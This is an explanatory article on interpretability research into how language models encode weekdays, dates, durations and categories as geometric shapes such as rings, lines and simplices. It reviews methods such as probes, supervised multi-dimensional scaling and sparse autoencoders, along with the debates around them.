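# The shapes of numbers, dates and categories inside language models, and the Platonic representation hypothesis

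## What does it mean for a language model to store a concept as a shape?

A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. To do this, it converts each piece of the text into a long list of numbers, which are the coordinates of a point, much as two numbers give a place on a map. Researchers often find that the points for a family of related words form a figure. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) mentions a circle for the months and a smooth curve for historical years. A model stores a concept as a shape when it places the concept's different values at different positions on such a figure. The days of the week are a convenient example because they come in a repeating order, yet each day also has its own identity.

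### From words to points

A model first splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For every token in its vocabulary, it stores a fixed list of numbers called an embedding. Each list has 768 numbers in OpenAI's GPT-2 small (2019) and several thousand in larger models. The embedding doesn't depend on context, so "Friday" starts with the same numbers whether it means the day or the character in *Robinson Crusoe*.

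The list then passes through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer has an attention module, which brings in information from other positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the list at each position separately. Both add their output to the list they received. Leaving out some rescaling steps, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, write the result after layer ℓ as

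h(ℓ) = h(0) + the sum of all attention and MLP outputs up to layer ℓ,

where h(0) is the embedding. The list h(ℓ) is the token's activation, or representation, at that layer. By the middle of the stack the Friday of the diary and the Friday of the novel have different activations, because attention has added different surroundings to each.

An activation is therefore one point in a space of 768 or more dimensions. Distances and angles in this space follow the same formulas as in three dimensions, even though nobody can picture it. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares the model to a bank of thousands of sliders that are adjusted for each input, with each slider moving the point along one direction. Inputs with similar slider settings have activations near one another.

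### Seeing, reading and changing the points

Suppose a researcher runs several hundred sentences containing weekday names through a model and saves the activation at each name. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which these points spread most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures most of the remaining spread, and so on. Plotting the points along the first two or three directions gives a low-dimensional picture of the cloud. PCA ignores which point belongs to which day, so it cannot force a pattern onto the labels, but it can easily miss one. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling* that PCA fails to find a feature that lies away from the directions of greatest variance. For example, if the topic of the sentence moves the points more than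 the day does, the plot will mostly show differences in topic.

A linear probe does use the labels. It is a small model, ŷ = Wh + b, that multiplies the activation h by weights W and adds a constant b. The researcher fits W and b on labelled examples, then tests the probe on new sentences. If it names the right day, the activations contain the day in a form that weighted sums can extract. Accuracy can depend heavily on how the researcher defines the labels. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes probes of OthelloGPT, a small model trained on records of the board game Othello. Probes for black and white stones reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for "my stone" and "your stone" reached 99%.

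Even a perfect probe doesn't show whether the model uses the information the probe reads. Researchers train the probe separately from the model, and *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) calls this disconnect a main limitation of the method. The probe may detect something that only correlates with the day, or later layers may never use the information. A probe can also succeed by memorising, which researchers check by giving each word a random label and training a second probe on those labels. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) cites a result by Voita and Titov in which accuracy was 97.5% on the real task and 91.9% on the random one, so the probe's accuracy alone showed very little. Lee and colleagues therefore distinguish the *formation* of a representation, which a probe can establish, from its *use*.

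To test whether a model uses the information in an activation, researchers intervene by changing part of the activation during a run and observing the output. In activation patching, the replacement part comes from another input. For example, a model might complete "Two days from Thursday is" with "Saturday". If replacing the weekday part of the Thursday activation with the same part from a sentence about Monday changes the answer to "Wednesday", the model was relying on that part. Other interventions add a chosen direction to the activation (steering) or delete the direction that a probe found. If a deletion changes nothing, that is weak evidence that the model doesn't use the information, as Barez and colleagues warn, since the model may hold a second copy or reach the answer by another route.

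### One concept, one direction

The idea that directions carry meaning goes back to word embeddings. In 2013 Mikolov and colleagues found that "king" minus "queen" gives roughly the same vector as "man" minus "woman", so that one fixed step leads from the male word to the female one. The regularity was patchy from the start. By Lee and colleagues' account, a popular set of embeddings named GloVe solved 75% of the analogies in one test and fewer than 30% in a larger one. The idea lasted all the same, and in 2022 Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, gave it its current name and form. Under the linear representation hypothesis, a network represents each feature of its input as a direction, and an activation is a weighted sum of such directions:

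h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + …

Here φ₁ might be the direction for "weekend" and α₁ the strength of that feature in the current sentence. Projecting h onto φ₁ measures the feature, and adding more of φ₁ to h strengthens it. The space can hold more features than it has dimensions, as long as few are active at once and their directions are nearly at right angles. Researchers call this superposition.

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) split the older hypothesis into the claim that every representation lies along a one-dimensional line and the claim that activations are sums of a few such representations at a time. They dispute only the first. One genuine ring would refute the claim that *all* features are single directions. Lee and colleagues observe that it would not refute the weaker claim that *some* are, because a defender can always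 reply that the ring was never one of them. They doubt that a claim this flexible should be called a hypothesis.

### The week as a line, a ring and seven clusters

We can number the days of the week from d = 0 for Monday to d = 6 for Sunday. A model could place them at equal steps along one direction, with day d at position d. It could also place them on a ring, at the point (cos(2πd/7), sin(2πd/7)), so that each day is a seventh of a turn from the next. Monday is then at (1, 0), Tuesday at (0.62, 0.78) and Sunday at (0.62, −0.78). Or it could give each day its own direction, which puts all seven at the same distance from one another and takes at least six dimensions. Tiblias and colleagues call these types linear, cyclical and categorical. In real activations, each day is a small cloud of points because the same word occurs in many sentences, so all three types produce seven clumps. The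 categorical type differs from the other two because its clumps have no order.

| Arrangement | Monday to Tuesday | Monday to Thursday | Monday to Sunday | Easy to read off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 1 | 3 | 6 | order |
| Ring | 0.87 | 1.95 | 0.87 | wrap-around |
| Clusters | 1 | 1 | 1 | identity |

If the days lie on a line from Monday at 0 to Sunday at 6, a single cut can separate the days before Thursday from the rest, but it can't isolate Wednesday, which has neighbours on both sides. Counting forward also fails past Sunday. Three days after Saturday is position 8, so the model must subtract 7 to get Tuesday.

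The ring removes that special case. Moving forward k days is a rotation by k sevenths of a turn from any starting day, so moving three days from Saturday reaches Tuesday without a correction. But the ring has no first day. Any weighted sum of its two coordinates rises around one part of the ring and falls around the other, so no such sum can put the days in order from Monday to Sunday. A straight cut can still separate Wednesday from the other days, but it cannot separate Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the other four.

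That last task is easy with seven clusters, because any group of days is the sum of the directions for its members. But the distances between the clusters don't reflect the order of the days. A linear operation can still map each day to the next, but only by storing seven separate pairings, and it could store alphabetical order just as easily.

### How a ring can be linear

The line fits the older hypothesis, with one direction for position in the week. The clusters fit it too, with seven directions and a yes or no on each. The ring does not, and for a time researchers called it "non-linear". Chris Olah argued in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that researchers had used "linear" to mean two different things: that features are one-dimensional, and that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense.

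A ring is a curve, so a single number, the angle, fixes a position on it. It nevertheless needs a plane to lie in. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) describes a count held in a similar way, on a curve of intrinsic dimension 1 inside a subspace that has more dimensions than that but far fewer than the whole activation space. "Feature manifold" is the general name for such a curve or surface. If u and v are two fixed vectors that span the plane of the weekday ring, then day d contributes

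cos(2πd/7)·u + sin(2πd/7)·v

to the activation. This is still a weighted sum of fixed vectors, and the model can add it to whatever else the activation holds. Olah asks for one more property, that a stronger presence of the feature should stretch its contribution without turning it. For the weekdays, the angle would then give the day and the distance from the centre would give how strongly the day figures in the sentence. A ring of this kind is linear in that it lies in a small linear subspace. It is just not one-dimensional.

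Engels and colleagues have a test for whether u and v are simply two ordinary features. A feature is reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into parts that vary independently, as latitude and longitude might, or into parts that never occur together. The seven clusters are reducible in the second way, since a word that means Monday does not also mean Tuesday. A continuous ring cannot be split in either way. For example, its cosine and sine do not vary independently, since the sine has to be 0 when the cosine is 1.

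The success of linear probes does not show that models store concepts as single directions. Each point on the ring lies in some direction from the centre, so a probe for "is it Wednesday?" can succeed whether the model holds a ring or seven separate features. *Circuits Updates* makes the same point about steering. More recent evidence is consistent with models having both kinds of feature. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) reports much one-dimensional structure in one layer of Qwen 3.5, and a long tail of richer shapes, including clusters.

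### Topology and geometry

A figure's topology consists of the properties that survive bending and stretching without tearing or fusing. Its geometry consists of its exact distances and angles. Squashing the weekday ring into an ellipse, or bending it through a third dimension, leaves it a closed loop with Sunday between Saturday and Monday, but the step from Monday to Tuesday may now be twice as long as the step from Wednesday to Thursday.

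According to *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025), the shape a model uses to represent a concept must have the same topology as the concept if the concept's values and their representations match one to one and continuously, given a mild technical condition. A range of values then gives a curve, a cycle gives a loop, and a set of m separate values gives m separate points. This does not determine the shape's geometry, and Modell and colleagues suggest why a model might bend a curve more than its topology requires. An arc is enough if later layers only need to read off the value z, but if they also need to read off z², z³ and higher powers as weighted sums, the curve has to wind through extra dimensions.

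Seven points by themselves don't form a loop, so calling the weekdays a ring is at first a statement about geometry, meaning that each day's nearest neighbours are the day before and the day after. It becomes a statement about topology only if the model also represents points between the days. Olah's example is "midnight on Tuesday", which should fall between Tuesday and Wednesday if the representation is continuous.

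Comparing shapes between models also requires deciding which differences to ignore, because each model has its own coordinates. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) sorts changes of coordinates by what they preserve. If any invertible linear change is allowed, planes remain planes but angles and lengths can change, so a circle counts as the same shape as an ellipse. If only rotations, reflections, shifts and uniform rescaling are allowed, the proportions must match too.

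In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which is that models converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they improve. Tiblias and colleagues found that models from three families mostly represent the same temporal concept with the same type of shape. They offer this as support for the hypothesis, because if separately trained models all represent the calendar as a ring, they may be learning one structure that exists outside any of them. Whether a shared ring is enough depends on what counts as the same representation, and Yao and colleagues object that the hypothesis doesn't specify this.

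## How can a line, a circle and a cluster be told apart?

Tiblias and colleagues found that separately trained models give the same temporal concept the same type of shape. This finding depends on how they decide which shape a cloud of activations has. Looking at a plot is not enough, because a ring viewed from the side looks like a line.

The standard methods don't settle the question either. PCA can miss a ring that lies away from the directions of greatest spread. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) finds directions along which the labelled groups are far apart compared with the spread inside each group. But it treats the labels only as names. Swapping "Tuesday" and "Saturday" throughout the data would give the same directions, so the result doesn't depend on the calendar order. Partial least squares (PLS) treats the labels as numbers and finds directions along which the activations rise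 and fall with them. If the days are numbered from Monday to Sunday, this gives a straight progression with Monday and Sunday at opposite ends. PLS can recover the ring only if the researcher first replaces each number with its sine and cosine, which amounts to assuming the ring. The three methods also have no common score, so clear LDA and PLS plots of the same activations don't show which shape fits better.

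### Fitting a chosen shape

Tiblias and colleagues instead propose supervised multi-dimensional scaling (SMDS), which starts from a guess about the shape. The researcher writes the guess as a distance function d(yᵢ, yⱼ), which gives how far apart two activations with labels yᵢ and yⱼ should be.

For the weekdays, let the labels run from 0 for Monday through 1/7 for Tuesday to 6/7 for Sunday, and let δ be the difference between two labels. If the days lie on a line, the distance is simply δ. If they lie on a circle of radius 1, the straight-line distance between two days is

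d = 2 sin(π · min(δ, 1 − δ)).

If they are clusters, the distance is 1 for every pair of different days.

The next step is to find a matrix W that projects the activations into a few dimensions, usually three, where their distances match the guess. The best W minimises the loss

L = Σ (‖W(xᵢ − xⱼ)‖² − d(yᵢ, yⱼ)²)²,

where xᵢ and xⱼ are activations and the sum runs over all pairs. Minimising this directly is slow, so Tiblias and colleagues take a shortcut that begins without the model. Classical multi-dimensional scaling can reconstruct a map from a table of distances between towns, and here it draws the ideal figure from the table of distances d. It squares the distances, centres the table by subtracting row and column averages, multiplies by −1/2, and takes the leading eigenvectors as coordinates, each scaled by the square root of its eigenvalue. For the weekdays on a circle, this gives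 a regular heptagon. A regression then finds the W that brings each activation as close as possible to its label's place on the figure:

W = YᵀX(XᵀX + αI)⁻¹.

Y holds the ideal coordinates, X holds the activations with their mean subtracted, and α = 0.1 sets a small penalty on large weights. W is therefore a linear probe that predicts a position on a figure instead of the name of a day.

The score comes from activations that played no part in the fit. Normalised stress compares their distances after projection with the ideal ones:

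S = Σ (‖Wxᵢ − Wxⱼ‖ − d(yᵢ, yⱼ))² / Σ d(yᵢ, yⱼ)².

A perfect fit has S = 0, and a projection that puts every activation on the same spot has S = 1. Tiblias and colleagues report −log S, so a higher score means a better fit. A score of 2.5 means the distances are off by about 29% (as a root mean square), and a score of 7 means about 3%. The researcher repeats the procedure for every candidate shape and compares the scores.

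The table lists seven candidates. In it, δ is the difference between two labels, δ′ is the difference between their logarithms, and M is the largest label.

| Shape | Distance function | Mon–Tue | Mon–Thu | Mon–Sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line | δ | 0.14 | 0.43 | 0.86 |
| Logarithmic line | δ′ | – | – | – |
| Semicircle | 2 sin(πδ/2) | 0.45 | 1.25 | 1.95 |
| Logarithmic semicircle | 2 sin(πδ′/2) | – | – | – |
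| Circle | 2 sin(π · min(δ, 1 − δ)) | 0.87 | 1.95 | 0.87 |
| Discrete circle | min(δ, M + 1 − δ) | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Clusters | 0 if the labels are equal, otherwise 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The semicircle is an open curve with Monday and Sunday at its ends, so it has the topology of a line. The discrete circle uses the number of steps around the ring and needs whole-number labels, here 0 to 6. The logarithmic shapes suit quantities that grow by multiples, such as durations, but they don't apply to weekdays numbered from 0 because 0 has no logarithm.

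### Eight temporal tasks in eight models

Each prompt describes three people who did the same thing at different times and stops where a name should follow. For example, Alice was born on 16 May, Bob on 10 March and Charles on 29 June, and the prompt ends with "The oldest is". Five sets of prompts cover calendar dates, times of day, durations, frequencies ("every day") and historical events ("the day Pius X became Pope"). Three more sets reuse the dates and times but ask about the season, about warm or cold months, or about the part of the day. Tiblias and colleagues saved every layer's activations at the end of the time expression, at the end of the prompt and at the answer. They labelled each prompt with the correct person's time.

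The models were small or mid-sized open models from 2024. Five had extra training to follow instructions: Llama at 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters, Qwen 2.5 at 3 billion and Gemma 2 at 2 billion. The other three were the base versions of the smallest Llama, the Qwen and the Gemma, without that training. For each model and task, the researchers divided the data into ten parts, fitted W on nine and scored it on the tenth, then repeated the whole cycle five times. As a control, they shuffled the labels for three of the models.

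| Task | Most common best shape | Models with that shape | Best scores (−log S) | Scores with shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar date | circle | 7 of 8 | 2.12–3.27 | 0.81–1.00 |
| Season | clusters | 8 of 8 | 6.05–8.50 | 0.86–1.00 |
| Warm or cold month | clusters | 4 of 8 | 6.02–7.55 | 0.21–0.38 |
| Duration | logarithmic line | 8 of 8 | 2.72–3.39 | 0.45–0.52 |
| Frequency | logarithmic line | 8 of 8 | 3.44–3.93 | 0.24–0.52 |
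| Historical event | semicircle | 6 of 8 | 1.10–2.64 | 0.48–0.74 |
| Time of day | circle | 7 of 8 | 1.14–1.51 | 0.68–0.99 |
| Part of the day | clusters | 8 of 8 | 6.18–8.80 | 0.90–1.00 |

Excluding the question about warm and cold months, 52 of the 56 combinations have the most common shape for their task. Two of the four exceptions are slight. The base Llama has a discrete circle for dates, which is still a ring, and the instruction-tuned Gemma has a semicircle for times of day. Both results changed to an ordinary circle when Tiblias and colleagues repeated the analysis on 500 random resamples of the data (bootstrapping).

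The other two exceptions concern historical events, where the base Llama has a discrete circle and the base Gemma has a logarithmic line. These two models answered only 1% of the questions correctly, and their scores have much wider error bars than the rest. The researchers say they analyzed only correctly answered prompts, which at 1% of 2,000 would leave about 20 examples, too few to establish a real difference between models.

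Warm and cold months give no usable comparison between the shapes. In the resampled results for each model, six of the seven shapes have exactly the same score, because any two clusters fit a line, an arc or a pair of clusters equally well. The circle scores zero. If the two labels are 0 and 1, the circular distance between them is zero, so they fall on the same point.

The ring for times of day is also weak at the end of the prompt, where Qwen's score was only 0.07 better with the real labels than with shuffled ones. Tiblias and colleagues found a clear ring earlier, at the time expression itself, and suggest that the two clock times in each prompt may interfere with each other later in the prompt. A shape can have the best score without fitting well, so the agreement of seven out of eight models on a circle means less here than it does for dates.

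The same method works for quantities with two coordinates. In prompts that name three cities and ask who lives closest to a given person, a sphere fitted best in all three models tested. In Llama, the sphere scored 2.29, against 2.12 for distances along the Earth's surface, 2.07 for a cylinder and 1.93 for a flat map. A flat map puts cities on either side of the Pacific at opposite edges, which a sphere avoids. In the duration prompts, which also contain a starting date, a flat sheet recovered both quantities, with duration along one axis and day of the year along the other.

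### How much a winning score proves

Many of the scores were close. In the resampled results for the instruction-tuned 3-billion-parameter Llama, dates scored 2.27 on a circle, 2.21 on a discrete circle, 2.15 on a semicircle and 1.85 on a line. The circle puts 31 December next to 1 January and the semicircle puts them as far apart as possible, yet the two shapes' scores differ by only 0.12. When the data was divided into ten parts, the best shape for most tasks was not significantly better than those ranked second to fourth. With resampling, it was significantly better for every task except warm and cold months. But resampling 500 times makes the average score on one dataset more precise without widening the gap between shapes, so a significant difference can still be small.

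Tiblias and colleagues suggest that a model may build several valid shapes for the same concept. Another explanation is that the projection W can stretch, squash or discard any direction. A good score therefore shows that the activations contain the shape in some linear view, but not that the distances between the original activations match it. In the terms Yao and colleagues use to compare models, SMDS cannot tell a circle from an ellipse.

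This freedom matters most when there are few labels. Suppose the four seasons form four tight clumps at the corners of a tetrahedron. A linear map can send those corners to any four points, including four points on a line or a ring. The same Llama model's results are consistent with this: it scores 6.85 for clusters, 6.55 for a semicircle, 6.52 for a circle and 6.31 for a line, all corresponding to errors of roughly 3–4%. These scores show that the seasons are well separated, but they are little help in deciding whether the seasons also have an order.

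The discrete circle scored only 2.92 on the same task because the distances it requires are geometrically impossible. It needs four points with neighbours 1 apart and opposite points 2 apart, but a square with sides of 1 has diagonals of 1.41. The figure that classical scaling produces from these distances would itself score only 2.86.

Clusters are at a disadvantage when there are many labels, because three dimensions have room for only four points that are all equally far apart. Clusters therefore could not have fitted 365 dates, and their score for dates in Llama, 0.46, reflects that limit as well as the activations. Seven weekday clusters would have the same problem. Tiblias and colleagues report that increasing the number of dimensions from two to ten affected the clusters but made little difference to the other shapes.

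The scores of plausible shapes differ most for durations and frequencies. In the same Llama model, durations scored 2.94 on a logarithmic line, where the step from days to weeks is about as long as the step from months to years, and 1.87 on an ordinary line. But the durations in the prompts ranged from one day to four years, with many more values at the short end, and Tiblias and colleagues note that their labels were logarithmically spaced. They leave open whether the compression of longer durations comes from the models or the dataset, although other researchers have reported similar compression for plain numbers.

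SMDS is also limited to a fixed set of seven shapes. If the true shape were a spiral, or a ring with a twist in a third dimension, one of the seven would still score best, and only low scores for all of them would suggest that none fits.

### One date, three questions

The shape can change with the question even when the dates stay the same. In the prompt about Alice, Bob and Charles, the 3-billion-parameter Llama's activations for the dates form a ring at the end of the time expression, most clearly in layer 3. If the prompt continues with "The oldest is", the activations at the end of the prompt also form a ring. If it continues with "The only one born in summer is", they form four clusters, one for each season. A question about cold months produces two clusters.

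Tiblias and colleagues compare this to switching between regression, where the output is a position on a scale, and classification, where it is a group. They also trace the shapes through the layers. The structure is strongest at the time expression in early layers, and appears at the end of the prompt and at the answer in later ones. Stress is higher at these later positions, perhaps because those tokens carry more information from the surrounding text.

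The comparison has a gap because the researchers changed the labels along with the question, from dates to seasons, and four labels can only produce four groups. The clusters show that Llama has the season available when the question requires it, but the ring could still be there, since the activations could hold the exact date in other directions. Checking this would require fitting the dates to the activations from the season prompts.

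### Whether the model needs the shape

Tiblias and colleagues tested whether Llama uses the directions that SMDS finds. They added random noise along those directions in the first layer, at the end of the time expression, and measured accuracy on questions about dates, seasons and parts of the day. Accuracy fell steadily as the noise grew, even when the noise was confined to two of the 3,072 dimensions. The same noise in randomly chosen directions had no detectable effect until it covered about 100 dimensions, and noise in all 3,072 reduced accuracy the most.

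The noise affected parts of the day least. Llama splits "19:37" into tokens for the hour, the colon and the minutes, and the noise went into the minutes token, which is seldom needed to tell morning from evening. Noise in later layers also had a weaker effect, possibly because the information had already spread to other tokens.

This is good evidence that Llama relies on information in those few dimensions. It is weaker evidence that the ring matters, since noise would also damage the answers if the same dimensions arranged the dates in a line or in scattered clumps. Telling these cases apart requires activation patching that moves a date from one place on the ring to another.

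Tiblias and colleagues also compared shape quality with accuracy. Across the three instruction-tuned Llama models, the only ones that did better than chance, higher shape scores went with more correct answers (Spearman rank correlation 0.513, p = 0.017). Across the study's three main models, which were small models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, the correlation was −0.034. A model can evidently have a well-formed shape without using it, since Qwen and Gemma formed clear rings for dates but chose the right name only 36% and 38% of the time, where guessing among three names would give 33%.

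Even the positive correlation is hard to interpret, because much of it seems to come from differences between tasks. Questions about seasons and parts of the day have high shape scores, as any four well-separated groups would, and are also among those the Llama models answer best. Within a single task, the relationship often disappears. For parts of the day and for historical events, the three Llama models rank in the opposite order on accuracy and shape score.

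### Why unordered categories form a simplex

If all values of a category are equally far apart, three of them form an equilateral triangle and four form a regular tetrahedron. In general, k values form a simplex, which has k corners and k − 1 dimensions. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) use the way a model chooses its next token to explain why categories should form simplices.

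In its last step, a language model scores every token y in its vocabulary by taking the dot product of the final activation λ and a stored vector for y, called the token's unembedding. The probability of each token is proportional to the exponential of its score. Park and colleagues first rescale the unembeddings so that they spread equally in all directions, which is called whitening. A matching change to λ keeps every probability the same. g(y) denotes the rescaled vector for y.

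Now suppose that some vector v represents "animal". Adding v to the activation should make animal words more likely. It should not change the odds of "dog" against "eagle", or of "table" against "chair", since otherwise v would represent more than "animal". Adding v raises each token's score by v·g(y), so this amount has to be the same for all animal words, and the same for all the others. With a suitable choice of origin,

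v·g(y) = b for animal words, and v·g(y) = 0 for all other words.

The number b gives the concept a length as well as a direction, so "animal" becomes a point. "Mammal", "bird", "fish" and "reptile" become points in the same way, and the category as a whole is the solid figure with those points as corners.

Park and colleagues also prove that this figure is a simplex if, for every possible set of probabilities over the k values, some context leads the model to those probabilities. A simplified case with one token per value shows why. If "bird" lay halfway between "fish" and "mammal", its score would always be the average of theirs, so the model could never rate it above both. If the weekdays lay on a flat ring, any single day could score highest, but the model couldn't express "Monday or Thursday", because whenever those two days tied, either Tuesday and Wednesday or the three days from Friday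 to Sunday would score higher. If the seven days were the corners of a simplex, the model could express any combination of them.

Unlike the cluster hypothesis in SMDS, the theorem doesn't require the corners to be equally far apart. Papyan and colleagues supported equal distances in 2020 by showing that in image classifiers and similar networks, the classes converge to the corners of a simplex in the final layer. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) notes that later studies found an analogous structure in next-token prediction. Park's argument also covers only the final layer, whereas SMDS covers all layers.

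Park and colleagues tested their theory on Gemma and LLaMA-3 with more than 900 concepts from WordNet, a hierarchical database of English words. The vectors for mammals, birds, fish and reptiles formed a tetrahedron in Gemma. The theory also predicts that the vector for a general concept is at right angles to the differences between the vectors for its subcategories, so moving from "mammal" to "bird" doesn't change the "animal" component. The measured vectors were close to this prediction.

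Critics replied that almost anything would pass these tests. *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, repeated the analysis with categories made of random words. The post reports that these also formed simplices, and that "joy" and "sadness" appeared at right angles although they are opposites. This happens because two random directions in a space of 2,048 dimensions, the size of Gemma's, are nearly at right angles, with a typical cosine of about 0.02, and four random points almost always form a tetrahedron. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* concludes that the results are "trivially true in high-dimensional spaces", and a longer version of the critique found the same geometry with random, untrained unembeddings.

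In a comment under the LessWrong post, one of the paper's researchers disputed the emotion result, reporting a cosine of 0.22 between "joy" and "sadness", and described new controls. Shuffling the unembeddings among the words still gave right angles, because the words for "mammal" are also among the words for "animal", and this overlap alone produces right angles. When the researchers estimated the two vectors from separate sets of words, the right angles disappeared for the shuffled words and remained for the real ones. This supports the claim about hierarchy but gives much less support to the claim about the simplex. For the simplex, the researcher stressed how the corners are defined and added that in practice the words are somewhat dispersed around them.

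Unrelated categories should therefore form a simplex, with every pair equally far apart, so finding one reveals little about what a model has learned. Unequal distances are more informative. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, found them in Gemma's unembeddings for a small family tree of organisms. The directions along which the unembeddings vary most first separate plants from animals, then divide each group further, for example separating birds from fish.

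A simplex of weekdays can also be mistaken for a ring. Its seven equidistant corners span six dimensions, and projecting them onto a suitable plane gives a regular heptagon with the days in calendar order. Projecting them onto a different plane puts the days in alphabetical order instead. SMDS could therefore show an excellent fit to a ring for seven clusters that have no order at all. Shuffling the labels example by example, as Tiblias and colleagues did, doesn't rule this out, because it breaks up the clusters as well as the ring. A stricter control would keep each day's examples together and put the seven days in the wrong order. The problem is smaller for calendar dates, because the held-out examples can include dates that weren't used in the fit, and these land in the right place only if neighbouring dates have neighbouring activations.

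## Do the days of the week form a continuous circle?

Seven unordered clusters can look like a ring if the researcher supplies the calendar order. Engels and colleagues looked for rings without supplying that order. They used an automatic method to group related parts of the activations in GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, and then plotted the groups. The days of the week and the months each lay in order around a ring in both models, as did the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2.

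Finding that the seven days of the week lie on a ring doesn't settle whether the model uses the spaces between them. If no text ever leads the model to produce an activation between two neighboring days, the curve connecting them is only a line the researcher drew on the plot.

### Taking activations apart

Under the linear representation hypothesis, an activation is the sum of a few feature directions from a very large stock. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that tries to recover this stock. It converts an activation x into a long list z of numbers, most of them zero, and rebuilds the activation from the list:

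z = ReLU(Ex), x̂ = Dz.

E and D are learned matrices, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of D is a dictionary element, which is a candidate feature direction. Training minimises the error in the rebuilt activation plus a penalty on the non-zero entries of z, so the SAE learns to describe each activation with few elements. The SAE that Engels and colleagues used for layer 7 of GPT-2 has about 25,000 elements for a 768-dimensional space.

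This scheme is poorly suited to a ring. Two elements can span the ring's plane, but then almost every point on the ring needs both, which the penalty discourages. If more elements are available, the penalty is lower when many of them are spread around the ring and each point uses only the nearest ones. Engels and colleagues checked this by training SAEs on points from an artificial circle. With ten elements available, the elements spread out around the circle and only some were active for each point, so the circle was split into ten features, none of which looked like a ring.

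To put the pieces back together, they grouped elements that point in similar directions into 1,000 clusters for GPT-2. For each cluster, they ran text through the model, kept only the part of each activation that the cluster's elements rebuilt, and applied PCA to the result. Keeping only that part removes the topic of the sentence and most other influences that could hide a ring from PCA on the full activations. On artificial data containing two circles, the procedure recovered both almost exactly.

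The rings in GPT-2 were usually clearest in the second and third principal components. The first component measured intensity, which also appeared as distance from the centre of the ring, so the whole figure is closer to a cone than a circle.

### Two scores for irreducibility

A round cloud of points could also come from two unrelated features plotted against each other. Engels and colleagues designed their irreducibility test to rule this out. Real activations are rarely exactly separable (made of independent parts) or exactly a mixture (made of parts that never occur together), so the test uses two scores to measure how close they are to each.

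The separability index is

S = min I(a; b),

where a and b are a point's two coordinates after a rotation, and the mutual information I measures how much one coordinate reveals about the other. It is zero if the two are independent. Engels and colleagues tried 1,000 angles and kept the smallest value, because one rotation that makes the coordinates independent is enough to make the feature separable.

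The mixture index is

M = max P(|v·f + c| < ε√E[(v·f + c)²]), with ε = 0.1.

Here f is a point, and v and c define a straight line across the plane. M is the largest share of the points that fits in a thin band around any such line. If a feature is a mixture, one of its parts is often inactive, so many points lie close to a line. In artificial examples, the fullest band held 64% of the points of a mixture, compared with 18% for an irreducible shape.

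Engels and colleagues ranked the 1,000 clusters by S × (1 − M), averaging each score over several planes. The days came 9th, the years 15th and the months 28th. These ranks support the scores but aren't independent evidence for the rings, because the researchers had already found the rings by looking through about 500 clusters. Another way of combining the two scores put the months 105th.

The scores also differ little between a ring with gaps and one without. An evenly filled circle has a mixture index of about 22%, because a band along its edge contains that share of the points. Seven tight clumps at the corners of a regular heptagon have an index of about 29%, because a band can contain two of the seven clumps. The separability index is high in both cases, because one coordinate nearly determines the other. But if each clump were a single point, the ring would be a mixture under the strict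 definition, because a line through two of the points contains two-sevenths of the data. Whether the weekday ring is irreducible therefore depends partly on whether there are points between the days.

### Why so few other shapes turned up

Engels and colleagues inspected about 2,000 of roughly 2,700 clusters in Mistral and found no clear shapes besides the days and the months. They suggest that they may have failed to recognise some shapes, that most shapes may need more than two dimensions, that the clustering may be too weak, or that there may be few shapes to find.

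Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, give reasons to distrust the clustering. They trained five types of SAE on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and collected activations for nine concepts, including days, years, ages, temperatures and colours. An SAE *captures* a shape if the same few elements are active all along it and trace it by varying in strength. Two or three elements would be enough for a flat ring. An SAE *shatters* a shape if each element covers its own stretch. *Dilution* is an intermediate case in which many elements overlap and no small group accounts for the whole shape.

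The SAEs spread each shape across many elements. When Bhalla and colleagues rebuilt each shape from a growing number of elements, the fit kept improving well past the number of dimensions that the shape occupies. On the weekday ring, the most active elements each responded to a particular day. Among the elements for calendar years, some responded to the final digit, and so became active every ten years, while others responded to the decade. Different types of SAE had different elements but placed each activation at nearly the same point along a given shape. The shape therefore seems to be a property of Llama's activations, though how it is divided among elements depends on the SAE.

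Elements that cover different parts of a shape may not point in similar directions, so grouping them by direction can miss the shape. Bhalla and colleagues compared five ways of grouping nine elements, three each for days, colours and temperatures. Similarity of direction did not separate the three groups. Two other measures did much better. The first was how often elements were active together. The second, taken from the Ising model that physicists use for interacting magnets, estimates how strongly two elements promote or exclude each other once the influence of all the others is removed. Exclusion is useful evidence that elements belong to the same set because a Monday element and a Thursday element, for example, are rarely active at once.

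Bhalla and colleagues used the Ising measure to find temperature, colour and political leaning without labels, and they also found an unexpected scale for the degree of measurement error in scientific text. The test covered only nine elements, and grouping by direction did find the weekdays in two models. Still, the short list of rings from GPT-2 and Mistral is poor evidence that such shapes are rare.

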